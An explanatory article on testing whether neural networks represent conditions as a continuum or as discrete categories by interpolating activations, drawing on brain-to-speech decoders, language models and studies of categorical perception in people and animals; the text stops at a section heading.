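# Testing whether a neural network represents conditions as a continuum or as discrete categories by interpolating activations

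## What the interpolation test does

The interpolation test checks whether a trained neural network represents two kinds of input as points on a continuum or as discrete categories. The experimenter mixes the network's activations for the two inputs in varying proportions, puts each mixture back into the network, and observes whether the result changes gradually or abruptly.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026) studied a network that decodes speech from electrodes inside one participant's brain. The network turns the electrode signals into a spectrogram, a chart of sound energy by frequency and time, which a second program converts to audio. The participant said sentences aloud, mouthed them silently, or only imagined saying them. The question is whether the network represents imagined speech as a fainter version of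 spoken speech or as a separate kind of signal that it handles differently.

Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from the motor cortex of four people with severe speech impairments. The patterns for imagined words had the same arrangement as the patterns for words the participants tried to say, only smaller, which looks like a difference of degree. But the recordings also contained a "motor-intent" dimension, a direction in the neural activity along which imagined and attempted speech separate clearly, by about as much as words differ from each other, or more. A network trained on signals like these could have picked up either pattern, so one has to look inside the network to find out which. From here on, "condition" means each kind of input being compared.

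### Layers, activations and patching

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result on. One complete computation from input to output is a forward run, often called a "forward pass" in the literature. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. In Maghsoudi and Mishra's decoder, a first layer with 64 channels picks out short patterns in the brain signal, a recurrent network then combines information over time, and a last layer produces 80 numbers for each short slice of sound. They recorded activations after the first layer and after the recurrent network.

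Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation for every token position at every layer. Each layer adds to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes, the stream has 4,096 numbers at each position, and each of the 32 layers adds two contributions to it: one from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and one from a feed-forward block (MLP). Attention draws on earlier positions but not later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model also predicts the next token from that position, which makes it a natural place to intervene.

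The site is the layer and position at which an experimenter records and replaces an activation. Replacing the activation is called activation patching, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains with three forward runs. In the first, the model completes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter swaps in the activation from the Eiffel Tower run at one site and lets the run continue. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the other answer in this context. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere.

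Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation for the Colosseum prompt carries many facts at once, including that the sentence is English, that it states something about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting the activation to zero disturbs all of these, while patching from "The Louvre is in" disturbs only the landmark, because the two prompts agree on everything else.

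### The test in four steps

The interpolation test is activation patching with a mixture in place of a straight swap.

1. Run the network on one input from each condition and record the activation at the chosen site. Call the two recordings A and B; they are the endpoints.
2. Pick a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1 and form the mixture (1 − α)A + αB.
3. Run the network again on the input that produced A, replace the activation at the site with the mixture, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
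4. Measure the result. This measurement, the read-out, may be a probability, a score for the quality of the decoded speech, or the distance of some later activation from its original value.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 over a range of α and plotting the read-out against α gives the response curve. The formula is often easier to understand as A + α(B − A), which moves a fraction α of the way from A to B in a straight line. At α = 0 the activation is unchanged, so the run must match the ordinary one if the code is working correctly.

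At α = 1, the run matches B's run exactly if the two texts differ only in the last token, because the recorded activations then differ only at that position, where B's activation has replaced A's. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) uses such pairs. If the texts differ earlier, the other positions still hold activations from A's text, and the output may be far from what B's own prompt would give.

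The number of steps varies widely. Maghsoudi and Mishra used five values of α. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) used 50, interpolating activations at the last position after the first layer of a language model.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer produces two numbers, and the recordings are A = (1, 4) and B = (5, 2). At α = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × (1, 4) + 0.25 × (5, 2) = (2, 3.5).

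This layer can feed into two different endings. The first is linear. It subtracts the second number from the first, adds 3 and divides by 6 to give a result L, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. The second ending also computes L but passes it through a steep threshold, 1 / (1 + e^(−40(L − 0.625))), which rises from near 0 to near 1 around L = 0.625.

| α | Mixture | Linear read-out | Steep read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
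| 0 | (1, 4) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | (2, 3.5) | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | (3, 3) | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | (4, 2.5) | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 1 | (5, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear column forms a ramp. The steep column forms a step, with a flat stretch at each end (a plateau) and a short stretch between them where nearly all the change happens (the boundary). Five values of α are only enough to place the boundary somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75.

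The mixtures in the second column are evenly spaced in both cases because the experimenter made them that way, so the difference between ramp and step comes entirely from what the network computes after the site. If that later computation, f, is linear, then f((1 − α)A + αB) = (1 − α)f(A) + αf(B), and the response curve is a straight line for any A and B. A step therefore requires something non-linear after the site. Real networks contain many non-linear operations, so a near-straight curve means that those operations either had little effect along this path or cancelled out.

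The two outcomes have identical top and bottom rows in the table, since both go from 0 to 1. An ordinary patching experiment produces only those rows, because it compares the untouched run (α = 0) with the complete swap (α = 1). It can show that the activation at the site matters, and how much, but not what happens between the two conditions. Maghsoudi and Mishra say they added interpolation to their patching experiments for this reason. Their decoder's output quality changed smoothly along the path, whereas Janiak and colleagues found a sharp jump between dissimilar prompts.

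### Morphing inputs and averaging weights

Psychologists blended stimuli long before anyone blended activations. *Categorical Perception* (2020) describes the classic cases. In 1957, Liberman and colleagues made a series of synthetic sounds running in even steps from "ba" to "da", and a later series used faces morphing from Kennedy to Clinton. The physical stimulus changes evenly along each series, but people's identification of it flips within a narrow range.

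The same method works on neural networks. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) uses Mandarin syllables resynthesized in 14 steps between a falling tone and a low tone. It plays them to a speech model and measures, at several layers, how close each step's activation is to the activations for the two ends. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (de Heer Kloots and Zuidema, 2024) uses a similar method with 11 steps from "lih" to "rih".

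An advantage of morphing the input is that human listeners can take the same test, so Kirby and colleagues could compare their model's curves with people's. But it answers a somewhat different question. A morphed sound passes through every layer of the network, so an abrupt change may arise in any of them, whereas a mixed activation tests only the layers after the site where it enters. Input morphing also needs a sensible halfway input. A sound between "lih" and "rih" can be synthesized, but there is no sentence halfway between two prompts, and a participant can't half imagine a word and half say it.

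An even blend of two activations can give a very different result from an even blend of the two inputs, even where both are possible. In *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012) blended pairs of face images both in the pixels and in the second layer of a network that could convert its activations back into images. In one case the pixel blend had two overlapping mouths, while the second-layer blend had one. Between images of different classes, pixel blends passed through implausible patterns, while blends in the deeper layer almost jumped from one class to the other.

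Interpolating activations is easy to confuse with interpolating weights, which uses the same formula to merge networks. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) computes (1 − λ)A + λB, where A and B are the complete sets of weights of two separately trained networks. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, while activations are what a network with fixed weights computes for one input. Interpolating weights therefore creates a new network at every value of λ. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which is the highest error along the path minus the average error of the two original networks. A high barrier means that the two networks do not merge well, but it does not show how either network represents imagined speech or any other condition.

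The interpolation test leaves the network's weights unchanged, whereas mixing activations during training alters them. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) describes a training method that blends hidden activations. This method concentrates the representations of each class in a smaller region and widens the gap between classes.

### Why the answer matters

Much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, relies on the idea that a network stores a property as a direction in activation space. In the simplest version of this idea, a point further along the direction represents more of the property. Shinkle and Heimersheim note that plateaus raise questions about this view. If the output stays the same for most of the way from A to B and then flips, the later layers do not treat a point 30 percent along the line as "30 percent B". They may treat it as plain A. The point may also be an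 activation unlike any that a real input produces, which would make the network's response hard to interpret.

Researchers often judge how much a direction matters by nudging an activation slightly along it and measuring the effect. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated real activations of the language model GPT-2 in random directions and found that the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Randomly generated activations showed no such plateau. They cautioned that the explanation might be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on activations unlike its usual ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that the tolerance also depends on the direction. So a nudge with no visible effect is weak evidence that a direction is unimportant, because the nudge may have been too small to leave the plateau.

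The effect of a large nudge can also be a very poor guide to the effect of one half as strong. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior, at increasing strengths for five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily and then dropped sharply. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made the model worse, and higher ones pushed it into a new and stable way of behaving. The remaining two vectors only suppressed the model's usual behavior. This is not the interpolation test itself, because steering pushes along a single direction instead of moving between two recorded activations.

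Whether a decoder represents speech mode as a quantity or as a label affects what an engineer can do with it. If it is a quantity, moving imagined-speech activations part of the way towards spoken ones might give part of the improvement. If it is a label, the partial move may achieve nothing until it crosses the boundary. A label can still be useful, however. Kunz and colleagues trained a speech decoder to respond to attempted speech and ignore inner speech, which protects a user's private thoughts and depends on telling the two apart reliably. Their recordings also suggest that one system can contain both kinds of representation, since the same patch of cortex held a graded copy of the words and a clear marker of the intention to speak.

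## What a continuum and discrete categories would each look like

"Continuum" and "discrete categories" can each describe more than one arrangement inside a network. Five arrangements are worth distinguishing. They would differ in the response curve, in the distances between the later activations that neighboring mixtures produce, and in where the activations from real inputs lie.

### Five hypotheses

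If the network represents the conditions as a continuum, it stores the difference between them as an amount, and later layers respond in proportion to that amount. The response curve is close to a straight line, so mixtures at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 produce evenly spaced activations in later layers. Any real inputs with an intermediate amount of the property produce activations near the middle of the line from A to B. If only two kinds of input exist, their activations will form two clusters even if the network would handle intermediate inputs smoothly.

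Attracting clusters are the opposite extreme. Each condition's activations occupy a compact region, and the later layers move any activation between the regions towards one of them. The name comes from neuroscience. *Place Cells, Grid Cells, Attractors, and Remapping* explains that an attractor is a stable state towards which a network moves once it is close enough. In a brain this happens over time, through connections that loop back, while in a feed-forward network it would have to happen over successive layers. The response curve has two plateaus with a narrow boundary between them, and the later activations for α = 0.2 and α = 0.4 nearly coincide.

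A network with a stretched continuum represents every gradation but spaces them farther apart near a category boundary. The response curve is S-shaped, with ends that still slope slightly. Neighboring mixtures always produce different later activations, and the differences are largest at the boundary. Real inputs fill the whole range but are sparser near the boundary, because the same inputs are spread over more space there.

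The representation may also be graded, with a threshold only at the last step. The activations then vary evenly through nearly all of the network, and the output changes abruptly, for example because the read-out records only which of two answers scores higher. The response curve can be as steep as it is for attracting clusters, but the later activations remain evenly spaced up to the threshold.

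In a curved continuum, real activations change gradually along a curved path. The straight line from A to B leaves that path, so the mixtures in the middle are off-distribution, meaning unlike any activations the network produces from real inputs. Their effect is hard to predict. The results may form a ramp or a step, or they may be worse in the middle than at either endpoint.

Curvature alone can produce a step. Suppose the real activations lie on a circular arc of 150 degrees, the property grows evenly with the angle, and the later layers respond only to the angle. (Something like this happens in networks that rescale each activation to a standard length before using it.) A quarter of the way along the straight line from A to B, the angle has covered only 9 percent of its range, and at three quarters it has covered 91 percent. Moving along the arc instead would produce a straight ramp from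 the same network. The middle of the straight line is also far from any real activation, about three quarters of a radius inside the arc.

| Hypothesis | Response curve | Distances between later activations of neighboring mixtures | Activations from real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even gradation | Near-straight ramp | Equal | Along the line from A to B |
| Attracting clusters | Two plateaus, narrow boundary | Near zero on each side, large across the boundary | Two compact groups with a gap |
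| Stretched continuum | S-shape whose ends still slope | Above zero everywhere, largest at the boundary | The whole range, thinner near the boundary |
| Graded with a threshold | Two plateaus, narrow boundary | Equal up to the threshold | Along the line from A to B |
| Curved continuum | Ramp, step, dip or bump | Often uneven on the straight path, even along the bend | Along a bend that misses the middle of the line |

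*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) writes the distance patterns as formulas and tests which best fits the way language models represent numbers. The formulas can be adapted to mixtures. The evenly graded pattern is then |αᵢ − αⱼ|, the distance between the two mixing coefficients. The stretched pattern adds a fixed amount λ when the two mixtures lie on opposite sides of the boundary. The purely categorical pattern is 0 for two mixtures on the same side and 1 otherwise. For α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with the boundary in the middle and λ = 0.5, the distances between neighbors are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 in the evenly graded pattern; 0.2, 0.7, 0.2 in the stretched pattern; and 0, 1, 0 in the categorical pattern.

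### What one response curve leaves open

Two small networks can give the same outputs but represent α differently. In the first, the later activation is a single number equal to α, and the final step applies the threshold 1 / (1 + e^(−20(α − 0.5))). In the second, an earlier layer applies the same function and the final step passes the result on unchanged. At α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, both networks give 0.00, 0.01, 0.50, 0.99 and 1.00. Their outputs also agree at every other α, so testing more values would not tell them apart. But from each of these five values to the next, the later activation changes by 0.25 every time in the first network, and by 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.01 in the second. By the definitions above, the first network has a graded representation and the second has clusters.

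Several other pairs are just as hard to tell apart from the output.

| Pair | When their response curves match | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting clusters and graded with a threshold | Whenever the two are equally steep | Distances between later activations |
| Attracting clusters and stretched continuum | When the stretching is strong | Whether mixtures on the same side stay distinct in later layers |
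| Stretched continuum and graded with a threshold | When the threshold is mild | Whether the distances peak at the boundary |
| Even gradation and stretched continuum | When the stretching happened before the site | Morphing the input instead of the activation |
| Curved continuum and any of the others | Depends on the bend | Whether real activations lie near the mixtures |

An evenly graded continuum and a stretched one can produce the same response curve when activations are interpolated. Suppose the early layers of a speech network spread out the sounds near the border between "b" and "d". Activations recorded after those layers already reflect the stretching, so evenly spaced mixtures of them cross the border region at an even pace. If the remaining layers are linear, the response curve is a straight line, although a series of morphed sounds would have produced an S-shaped curve in the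 same network. Interpolating at a late layer can therefore make a network look less categorical than it is.

Even the sharpest step in such a curve is normally a steep slope, because matrix multiplication, attention and the usual non-linear functions are all continuous, so a small enough change in α makes only a small change in the output. In the two small networks above, the output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over about 22 percent of the path, whereas a straight ramp from 0 to 1 would take 80 percent. True jumps do occur where the computation selects among discrete options, for instance when the read-out is the single most likely word or when a network sends each activation to only a few of its sub-networks. Elsewhere, it is more useful to measure how unevenly the output changes along the path than to look for a jump.

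### Identification and discrimination

Psychologists faced the same ambiguity with speech. In their 1957 experiment with synthetic syllables, Liberman and his colleagues asked whether listeners tell two syllables with a similar acoustic difference apart more easily when they lie on opposite sides of a boundary between speech sounds than when they lie on the same side.

Experiments of this kind use two tests. In an identification test, the listener hears one sound and names it. The 1957 series continued past "d" to "g", and *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* describes a second rapid switch between those two sounds. In a discrimination test, the listener compares nearby sounds and judges whether they differ, without having to name them.

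Identification alone can't distinguish a continuum from discrete categories, because the listener has only a few answers to choose from. Someone who hears every gradation still has to say "b" or "d" and will switch somewhere near the middle, so a graded representation with a threshold can look categorical. Discrimination shows whether the listener keeps any detail that the label leaves out. Suppose a listener calls two neighboring sounds "b" on 95 and 90 percent of trials, and another pair, the same distance apart, "b" on 80 and 20 percent. If the listener had only the labels to go on and labeled each sound independently, the labels would differ on 14 percent of trials for the pair inside the category and 68 percent for the pair across the boundary. If the listener discriminates the pair inside the category much better than those labels allow, the listener must be hearing more than the category.

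Researchers use different criteria for categorical perception. According to *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*, perception is categorical when identification predicts discrimination, which happens more reliably for consonants than for vowels. Cacioli instead requires a discrimination peak higher than identification alone would predict, along with extra distance in the representation. The first criterion fits attracting clusters, because a listener who keeps only the label cannot discriminate better than the labels predict. A peak above that prediction requires additional detail near the boundary, so Cacioli's criterion fits a stretched continuum.

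McMurray (2022) goes further in *The myth of categorical perception* and calls categorical perception in speech an artifact of task demands. A discrimination task may lead listeners to name the sounds, for example if a name is easier to remember than a sound. The discrimination peak would then partly reflect how listeners handle the task. These tasks do not appear to require naming, which is why their results once seemed to show that listeners perceive speech only as categories.

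Eye movements can reveal gradation that a forced choice hides. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes an experiment with a series of sounds from "beach" to "peach" that differed in voice onset time, the delay before the vocal cords begin to vibrate. Listeners clicked on a picture of the word they heard while a camera tracked their gaze. They looked at the peach more when the delay was 10 milliseconds than when it was 0, even on trials where they went on to click the beach. The gradation therefore persisted where the clicks alone would have suggested a pure category. In an interpolation test, a read-out with two possible answers can hide gradation in the same way, and measuring the later activations can reveal it.

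A shallow curve is as hard to interpret as a steep one. *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception* points out that the slope of an averaged identification curve depends on both how graded a listener's categories are and how consistently the listener answers. A listener who switches sharply between categories, but at a different place on each trial, can produce the same gentle slope as one who hears ambiguous sounds as intermediate every time.

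### Recording from brains while the input morphs

Neuroscientists can measure behavior and internal activity along the same series of stimuli. Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2002), in *Visual Categorization and the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, trained two monkeys to sort computer-generated animals into cats and dogs. The images were blends of three cats and three dogs, and each belonged to the category that contributed more than half of it. On each trial a monkey saw one image, waited a second, saw another, and released a lever if the two belonged to the same category. Because the monkeys released the lever for any match, whether cats or dogs, neural activity that distinguished cats from dogs could not simply be preparation for a movement. The researchers also compared the images themselves and found that neighboring blends differed no more across the category boundary than elsewhere.

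The monkeys classified 60:40 blends of cat and dog correctly about 90 percent of the time. When an image was only 53.3 percent cat or dog, they were still correct about 65 percent of the time, which is above chance. Of 395 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, 96 fired differently for cats and dogs overall. Among neurons that distinguished between individual images, average firing differed between the categories, but not detectably between a pure cat and a 60 percent cat.

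The underlying effect was moderate. For each neuron, Freedman and colleagues measured the difference in firing between images across the boundary and between equally spaced images within a category. They subtracted the second difference from the first and divided the result by their sum to get an index from −1 to 1. The average was 0.09 during the image phase of the trial and 0.16 during the wait. An index of 0.16 means the difference across the boundary was about 1.4 times as large as the difference within a category. The researchers attribute the modest averages partly to pooling over a whole phase of the trial and over many neurons, some of which carried much stronger signals. Across the population, the result looks more like a stretched continuum than a complete collapse into two clusters.

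The boundary came from learning. When the researchers retrained one monkey to sort the same images into three new groups, each centered on one cat and one dog, the index for the new boundaries during the wait was again 0.16 among neurons that distinguished individual images. The index for the old cat–dog boundary was no longer above zero. The recorded brain area also matters. Cromer, Roy and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of Primate Prefrontal and Premotor Cortex Neuronal Activity Visual Categorization*, note that the inferior temporal cortex, an earlier visual stage, does not seem to favor category over physical appearance.

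Experiments on the rat hippocampus have found evidence of both a continuum and discrete categories. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot and together map its surroundings. If the maps for two enclosures are discrete attractors, the cells' firing should change little when an enclosure is altered slightly, then change all at once when the alteration is large.

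*Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin* (Latuske, Kornienko and colleagues, 2018) compares two experiments in which researchers gradually changed a square enclosure into a round one. In one, rats first learned a square and a circle that differed in color and texture as well as shape. After three days, the researchers switched to an adjustable box that could take either shape. Four of the six rats had clearly separate maps for the two shapes, and these four then explored a series of intermediate shapes. Their place cells produced either the square map or the circle map, with little evidence of anything in between, and cells recorded together switched at the same point.

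Leutgeb, Leutgeb and colleagues (2005), in *Progressive Transformation of Hippocampal Neuronal Representations in "Morphed" Environments*, found a gradual change instead. They trained rats for 16 to 19 days in the same adjustable box, set to a square or a circle. Most cells fired in the same places in both shapes and changed only how strongly they fired. Over five intermediate shapes, different cells changed at different points. In CA3, a hippocampal region with many connections between its own cells, activity also depended on the preceding shapes, an effect called hysteresis. An interpolation test avoids hysteresis if each mixture is processed in a separate run, with no state carried over.

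Latuske and colleagues list three differences that might explain the opposite results: how completely the maps differed, whether the two shapes alternated or came in random order during training, and whether the intermediate shapes came in random order or in sequence. They don't determine which of these mattered. The order of the intermediate shapes seems the least likely explanation, because scrambling them in the experiment that found gradual change produced the same population pattern. Colgin, Leutgeb and Jezek (2010), in *Attractor-map versus autoassociation based attractor dynamics in the hippocampal network*, later found both outcomes in a single study, where the maps switched abruptly at the midpoint in one group of animals and changed gradually in another.

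The gradual result does not rule out discrete states either. Solstad, Yousif and Sejnowski (2014), in *Place Cell Rate Remapping by CA3 Recurrent Collaterals*, built a model of CA3 that stored one pattern of activity for the square and one for the circle. Feedback connections pulled the model's activity towards the stored patterns. When the two patterns used entirely different cells, the model switched abruptly, and its cells changed largely together. When the patterns shared 12 of the 18 cells at each position, some cells changed gradually and others abruptly, at different points in the series, and the population average was smooth. A version without feedback also gave a smooth average, but each of its cells followed the input.

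To test whether the smooth average hid attractors, Solstad and colleagues fed the model 1,000 random contextual inputs that matched neither enclosure. With the overlapping patterns, the output correlated at 0.66 with one of the stored patterns but at only 0.38 with the input, which showed that the average had hidden attractors. Averaging response curves over many prompts can hide sharp switches in the same way. If five pairs of prompts switch sharply at α = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their average climbs in small steps and looks like a ramp. Plotting each pair separately shows the switches.

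### Why learning to classify stretches the representation

In *Categorical Perception*, Laurent Bonnasse-Gahot and Jean-Pierre Nadal explain why a network that learns to sort inputs should develop a stretched continuum. Far from a category boundary, a small change in the input doesn't change the correct label, so the network loses little by treating similar inputs alike. Precision matters most near the boundary, where the same small change can alter the label and noise in the activations can push an input to the wrong side.

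They make this exact with Fisher information, which measures how much the probabilities of a noisy outcome change when one shifts a parameter slightly. Let x be the position of an input along a series and r the noisy activation it produces. The Fisher information of the activations is

F_code(x) = the average over r of (d/dx ln P(r | x))².

If every unit has independent Gaussian noise with the same variance σ², F_code(x) is the squared speed at which the average activation moves as x changes, divided by σ². A high value means that a small step in the input moves the average activation far relative to the noise. F_code(x) also links the representation to the discrimination test, because an ideal observer of the activations can tell x from x + δx with sensitivity d′ = |δx| √F_code(x).

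A second quantity, F_cat(x), measures how fast the probability of each category changes with x. With two categories, and P(x) as the probability that the input belongs to category B, it is

F_cat(x) = P′(x)² / [P(x)(1 − P(x))].

For a logistic curve with steepness k, this simplifies to k²P(1 − P). It is k²/4 at the boundary, where P = 0.5, and about 25 times smaller where P = 0.99.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that, with many units, making the activations as informative as possible about the category amounts to minimizing the cost

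C = ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx,

where p(x) is how common each input is. The ratio is costly wherever the category changes quickly and the activations do not. Take two groups of inputs, equally common, with F_cat = 25 near the boundary and F_cat = 1 away from it, and suppose the network has a total of 10 units of F_code to share between them. An even split, 5 and 5, costs 1.3. Giving 8 to the inputs near the boundary and 2 to the others brings the cost down to about 0.91. If sensitivity were free, the network could raise it everywhere, so the argument depends on some limit of this kind.

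Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) restate the result for deep networks in *Category learning in deep neural networks*. They state that optimal learning makes the sensitivity of the activations follow that of the category, which expands the space near decision boundaries.

In *Categorical Perception*, a network with two hidden layers learned to recognize handwritten digits and processed a series of images morphing from a 4 to a 9. The distances between activations for neighboring images were fairly even along the series before training, but afterward they peaked at the boundary between the digits, more strongly in the deeper layer. These distances were a proxy for Fisher information, which is harder to compute. *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (2023) computed Fisher information directly for a 4-to-9 series, averaging over ten networks, and found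 that learning raised it at the boundary.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a separate network to compress images of digits into short codes and rebuild the images from them. They interpolated between the codes of two digits, so every rebuilt image stayed close to a plausible digit. Blending the pixels would have superimposed the two digits and produced implausible images, just as a straight line between two points on a curved continuum leaves the curve.

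A network can represent the same images differently at different depths, so a claim that it represents something categorically should specify the layer. In one experiment, researchers trained a convolutional network, a type that looks for local patterns in an image, to tell photographs of cats from dogs with about 95 percent accuracy. They then showed it a loop of morphed images that went from a dog to a cat, to another cat, to another dog and back to the start. In the early layers, the difference between neighboring images did not peak at the cat–dog boundary. It was largest where a tongue stuck out of a mouth, a detail that had no effect on the more categorical later layers. In the last convolutional layers, the difference peaked clearly at the boundary, but images within each category were still distinguishable, as they would be in a stretched continuum. In the final hidden layer, only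 images on opposite sides of the boundary were distinguishable, which is the distance pattern of attracting clusters.

The theory applies to categories that a network is trained to tell apart. A decoder that learns to reconstruct sound from brain signals isn't trained to classify the speech mode, so the theory gives no direct reason to expect a stretch between imagined and spoken speech. A language model does learn a kind of classification, because it is trained to predict the next token from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, stretching is more likely between prompts that call for different next tokens than between prompts that differ only in wording.

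## Choosing the conditions, the layer and the path

Moving along a straight line from A to B changes everything that differs between the two inputs, including differences the experimenter is not studying. If A comes from one sentence spoken aloud and B from another sentence imagined, the response curve reflects changes in both sentence and speech mode, and a step in the curve could come from either.

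### Matching the inputs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*, Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta (2026) always pair recordings of the same sentence, so they attribute differences in the decoder's activations to the speech mode. They use VocalMind, a public dataset in which one participant produced 100 Mandarin sentences aloud, mimed and imagined, twice in each mode. Some of the difference must also be chance, because no two attempts at a sentence produce the same brain signal. To check how much, one can interpolate between the two spoken versions of a sentence, which gives a curve unaffected by speech mode, and compare it with the curve from imagined to spoken.

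Researchers usually match conditions in language models by using two prompts that differ only in the last token. Janiak and colleagues paired "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same words ending in "in". The prompts line up token by token, but changing "very" to "in" alters the grammar, the meaning and the most likely next word ("quiet" after "very", "a" after "in"). A researcher who wants to study only one of these differences needs several pairs that share it and vary in the others.

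### Aligning recordings that unfold over time

The activations for a spoken sentence form a table with one row per time step, and the mixture combines row 10 of A with row 10 of B. If the participant had reached the third syllable by row 10 in one recording but only the second in the other, the mixture blends two different syllables. Maghsoudi, Chillale and Shamma (2026), in *Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech*, note that imagined speech lacks external timing cues, which makes it harder to line up brain activity with the sounds.

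Misalignment in time can distort the middle of a path even when both recordings represent the same thing. For example, a unit's activation might follow a sine wave that repeats once per syllable, at four syllables a second, in two recordings that are identical except that the second lags. Averaging the two waves gives a wave of the same frequency, but its height is multiplied by cos(φ/2), where φ is the lag in degrees and a full cycle is 360 degrees. A lag of 62.5 milliseconds, a quarter of a cycle, leaves 71 percent of the height, and a lag of 125 milliseconds makes the waves cancel.

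One remedy is dynamic time warping, an algorithm that stretches and squeezes one recording to fit another, but it improves the fit between almost any two recordings. *Decoding spectrotemporal features of overt and covert speech from the human cortex* describes reconstructing sound from brain activity and warping the result to fit the original speech. The average correlation was 0.50 for speech aloud, 0.34 for covert speech and 0.30 for a baseline control. Anyone who warps recordings before interpolating should therefore also warp a control pair, such as two different sentences.

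Warping may not always be necessary. *Mu rhythm motor–auditory delay in imagined speech mirrors overt speech timing* reports that, when people imagined speaking, a change in motor regions came about 120 milliseconds before one in auditory regions, much as in speaking aloud. That suggests imagined speech can run at normal speed, although one delay isn't enough to establish that the syllables line up over a whole sentence. Maghsoudi and Mishra found intermediate mixtures less stable at their decoder's recurrent layer than at its first layer, and suspect that the recurrent layer needs closer alignment.

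### Replacing the whole layer or one position

No connection in their decoder skips a stage, so replacing the complete output of any stage with a mixture makes the final output depend only on that mixture.

This means that interpolating from A to B while the network processes A's input is the same experiment as interpolating from B to A while it processes B's input, with α reversed, so the two curves must mirror each other. Maghsoudi and Mishra report that their curves are symmetric across directions. If they used the same trained decoder in both directions, this symmetry confirms that their code works but is not evidence about how the decoder represents speech.

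The run at α = 1 must also reproduce B's ordinary run. When Maghsoudi and Mishra replaced all the activations for imagined or mimed speech with those for spoken speech, the output correlated at 0.954 with the true sound in both cases. Since nothing of the original input remains, both figures should equal the score for spoken speech processed normally, but that score is 0.752. The decoder, the sentences or the scoring must have differed between the normal run and the replacement runs.

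In a transformer, replacing A's residual stream with B's at every position after some layer produces B's output, because later layers receive nothing else from earlier ones. Replacing it at one position leaves A's activations at the others. For their larger experiments, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and mixed activations only at the last position, after the first layer. At α = 1, the model has A's activations for the first nine tokens and B's activation for the last, which has passed through only one layer with B's text. This is closer to A's prompt with a new last token than to B's prompt. The mismatch isn't visible in the curves because Janiak and colleagues divide each distance by the distance at α = 1, so every curve ends at 1 however far the output is from B's own.

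Mixing activations at every position would make the endpoint match B's real output, but it would also blend unrelated words throughout the text, which is the alignment problem again. If the prompts differ only in the last token, mixing at that position is enough.

### Early or late

Janiak and colleagues mixed activations after either the first or the seventh of the 28 layers in Qwen2-1.5B, a language model. Mixing after the seventh layer gave smoother curves, though they still had a marked jump near the middle.

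Some smoothing is expected, because the final activation in a residual stream is the mixture plus whatever the later layers add. Only these additions can make the change abrupt, and there are fewer of them after a later site. A ramp at a late site is therefore weaker evidence for a continuum than a ramp at an early one, and a step at a late site is more striking.

### When everything after the site is linear

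At the limit, the test can't detect categories at all. As in the worked example at the start, a linear computation turns a mixture of two activations into the same mixture of their outputs. If y_A and y_B are the outputs of the two ordinary runs, the output for a mixture is exactly

(1 − α)y_A + αy_B.

This still holds if the computation also adds a constant c, because (1 − α)c + αc = c. The outputs at the two endpoints determine the outputs along the whole path, so running the mixtures in between adds no information. Even if the activations for spoken and imagined speech formed two tight clusters with a wide gap between them, the output would still change at a constant rate from one to the other. This applies to the recurrent site in Maghsoudi and Mishra's decoder, where only a linear layer follows. A score computed from the output may still curve along the path if the score is a nonlinear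 function of the output.

One extra run is enough to check a site for this problem. If the output at α = 0.5 equals the average of the two endpoint outputs for every pair of inputs, to within rounding error, the site is too late in the network for the test.

In language models, the rule is close to exact after the last layer, but it still doesn't hold perfectly. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, writes the final computation as softmax(W_u · norm(h)). The model normalizes the activation h, multiplies it by the matrix W_u to get a raw score for each token, and converts the scores to probabilities. The raw scores would follow the rule exactly if the model didn't normalize h first, and the size of the deviation can be calculated with simple geometry.

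### How a straight path turns

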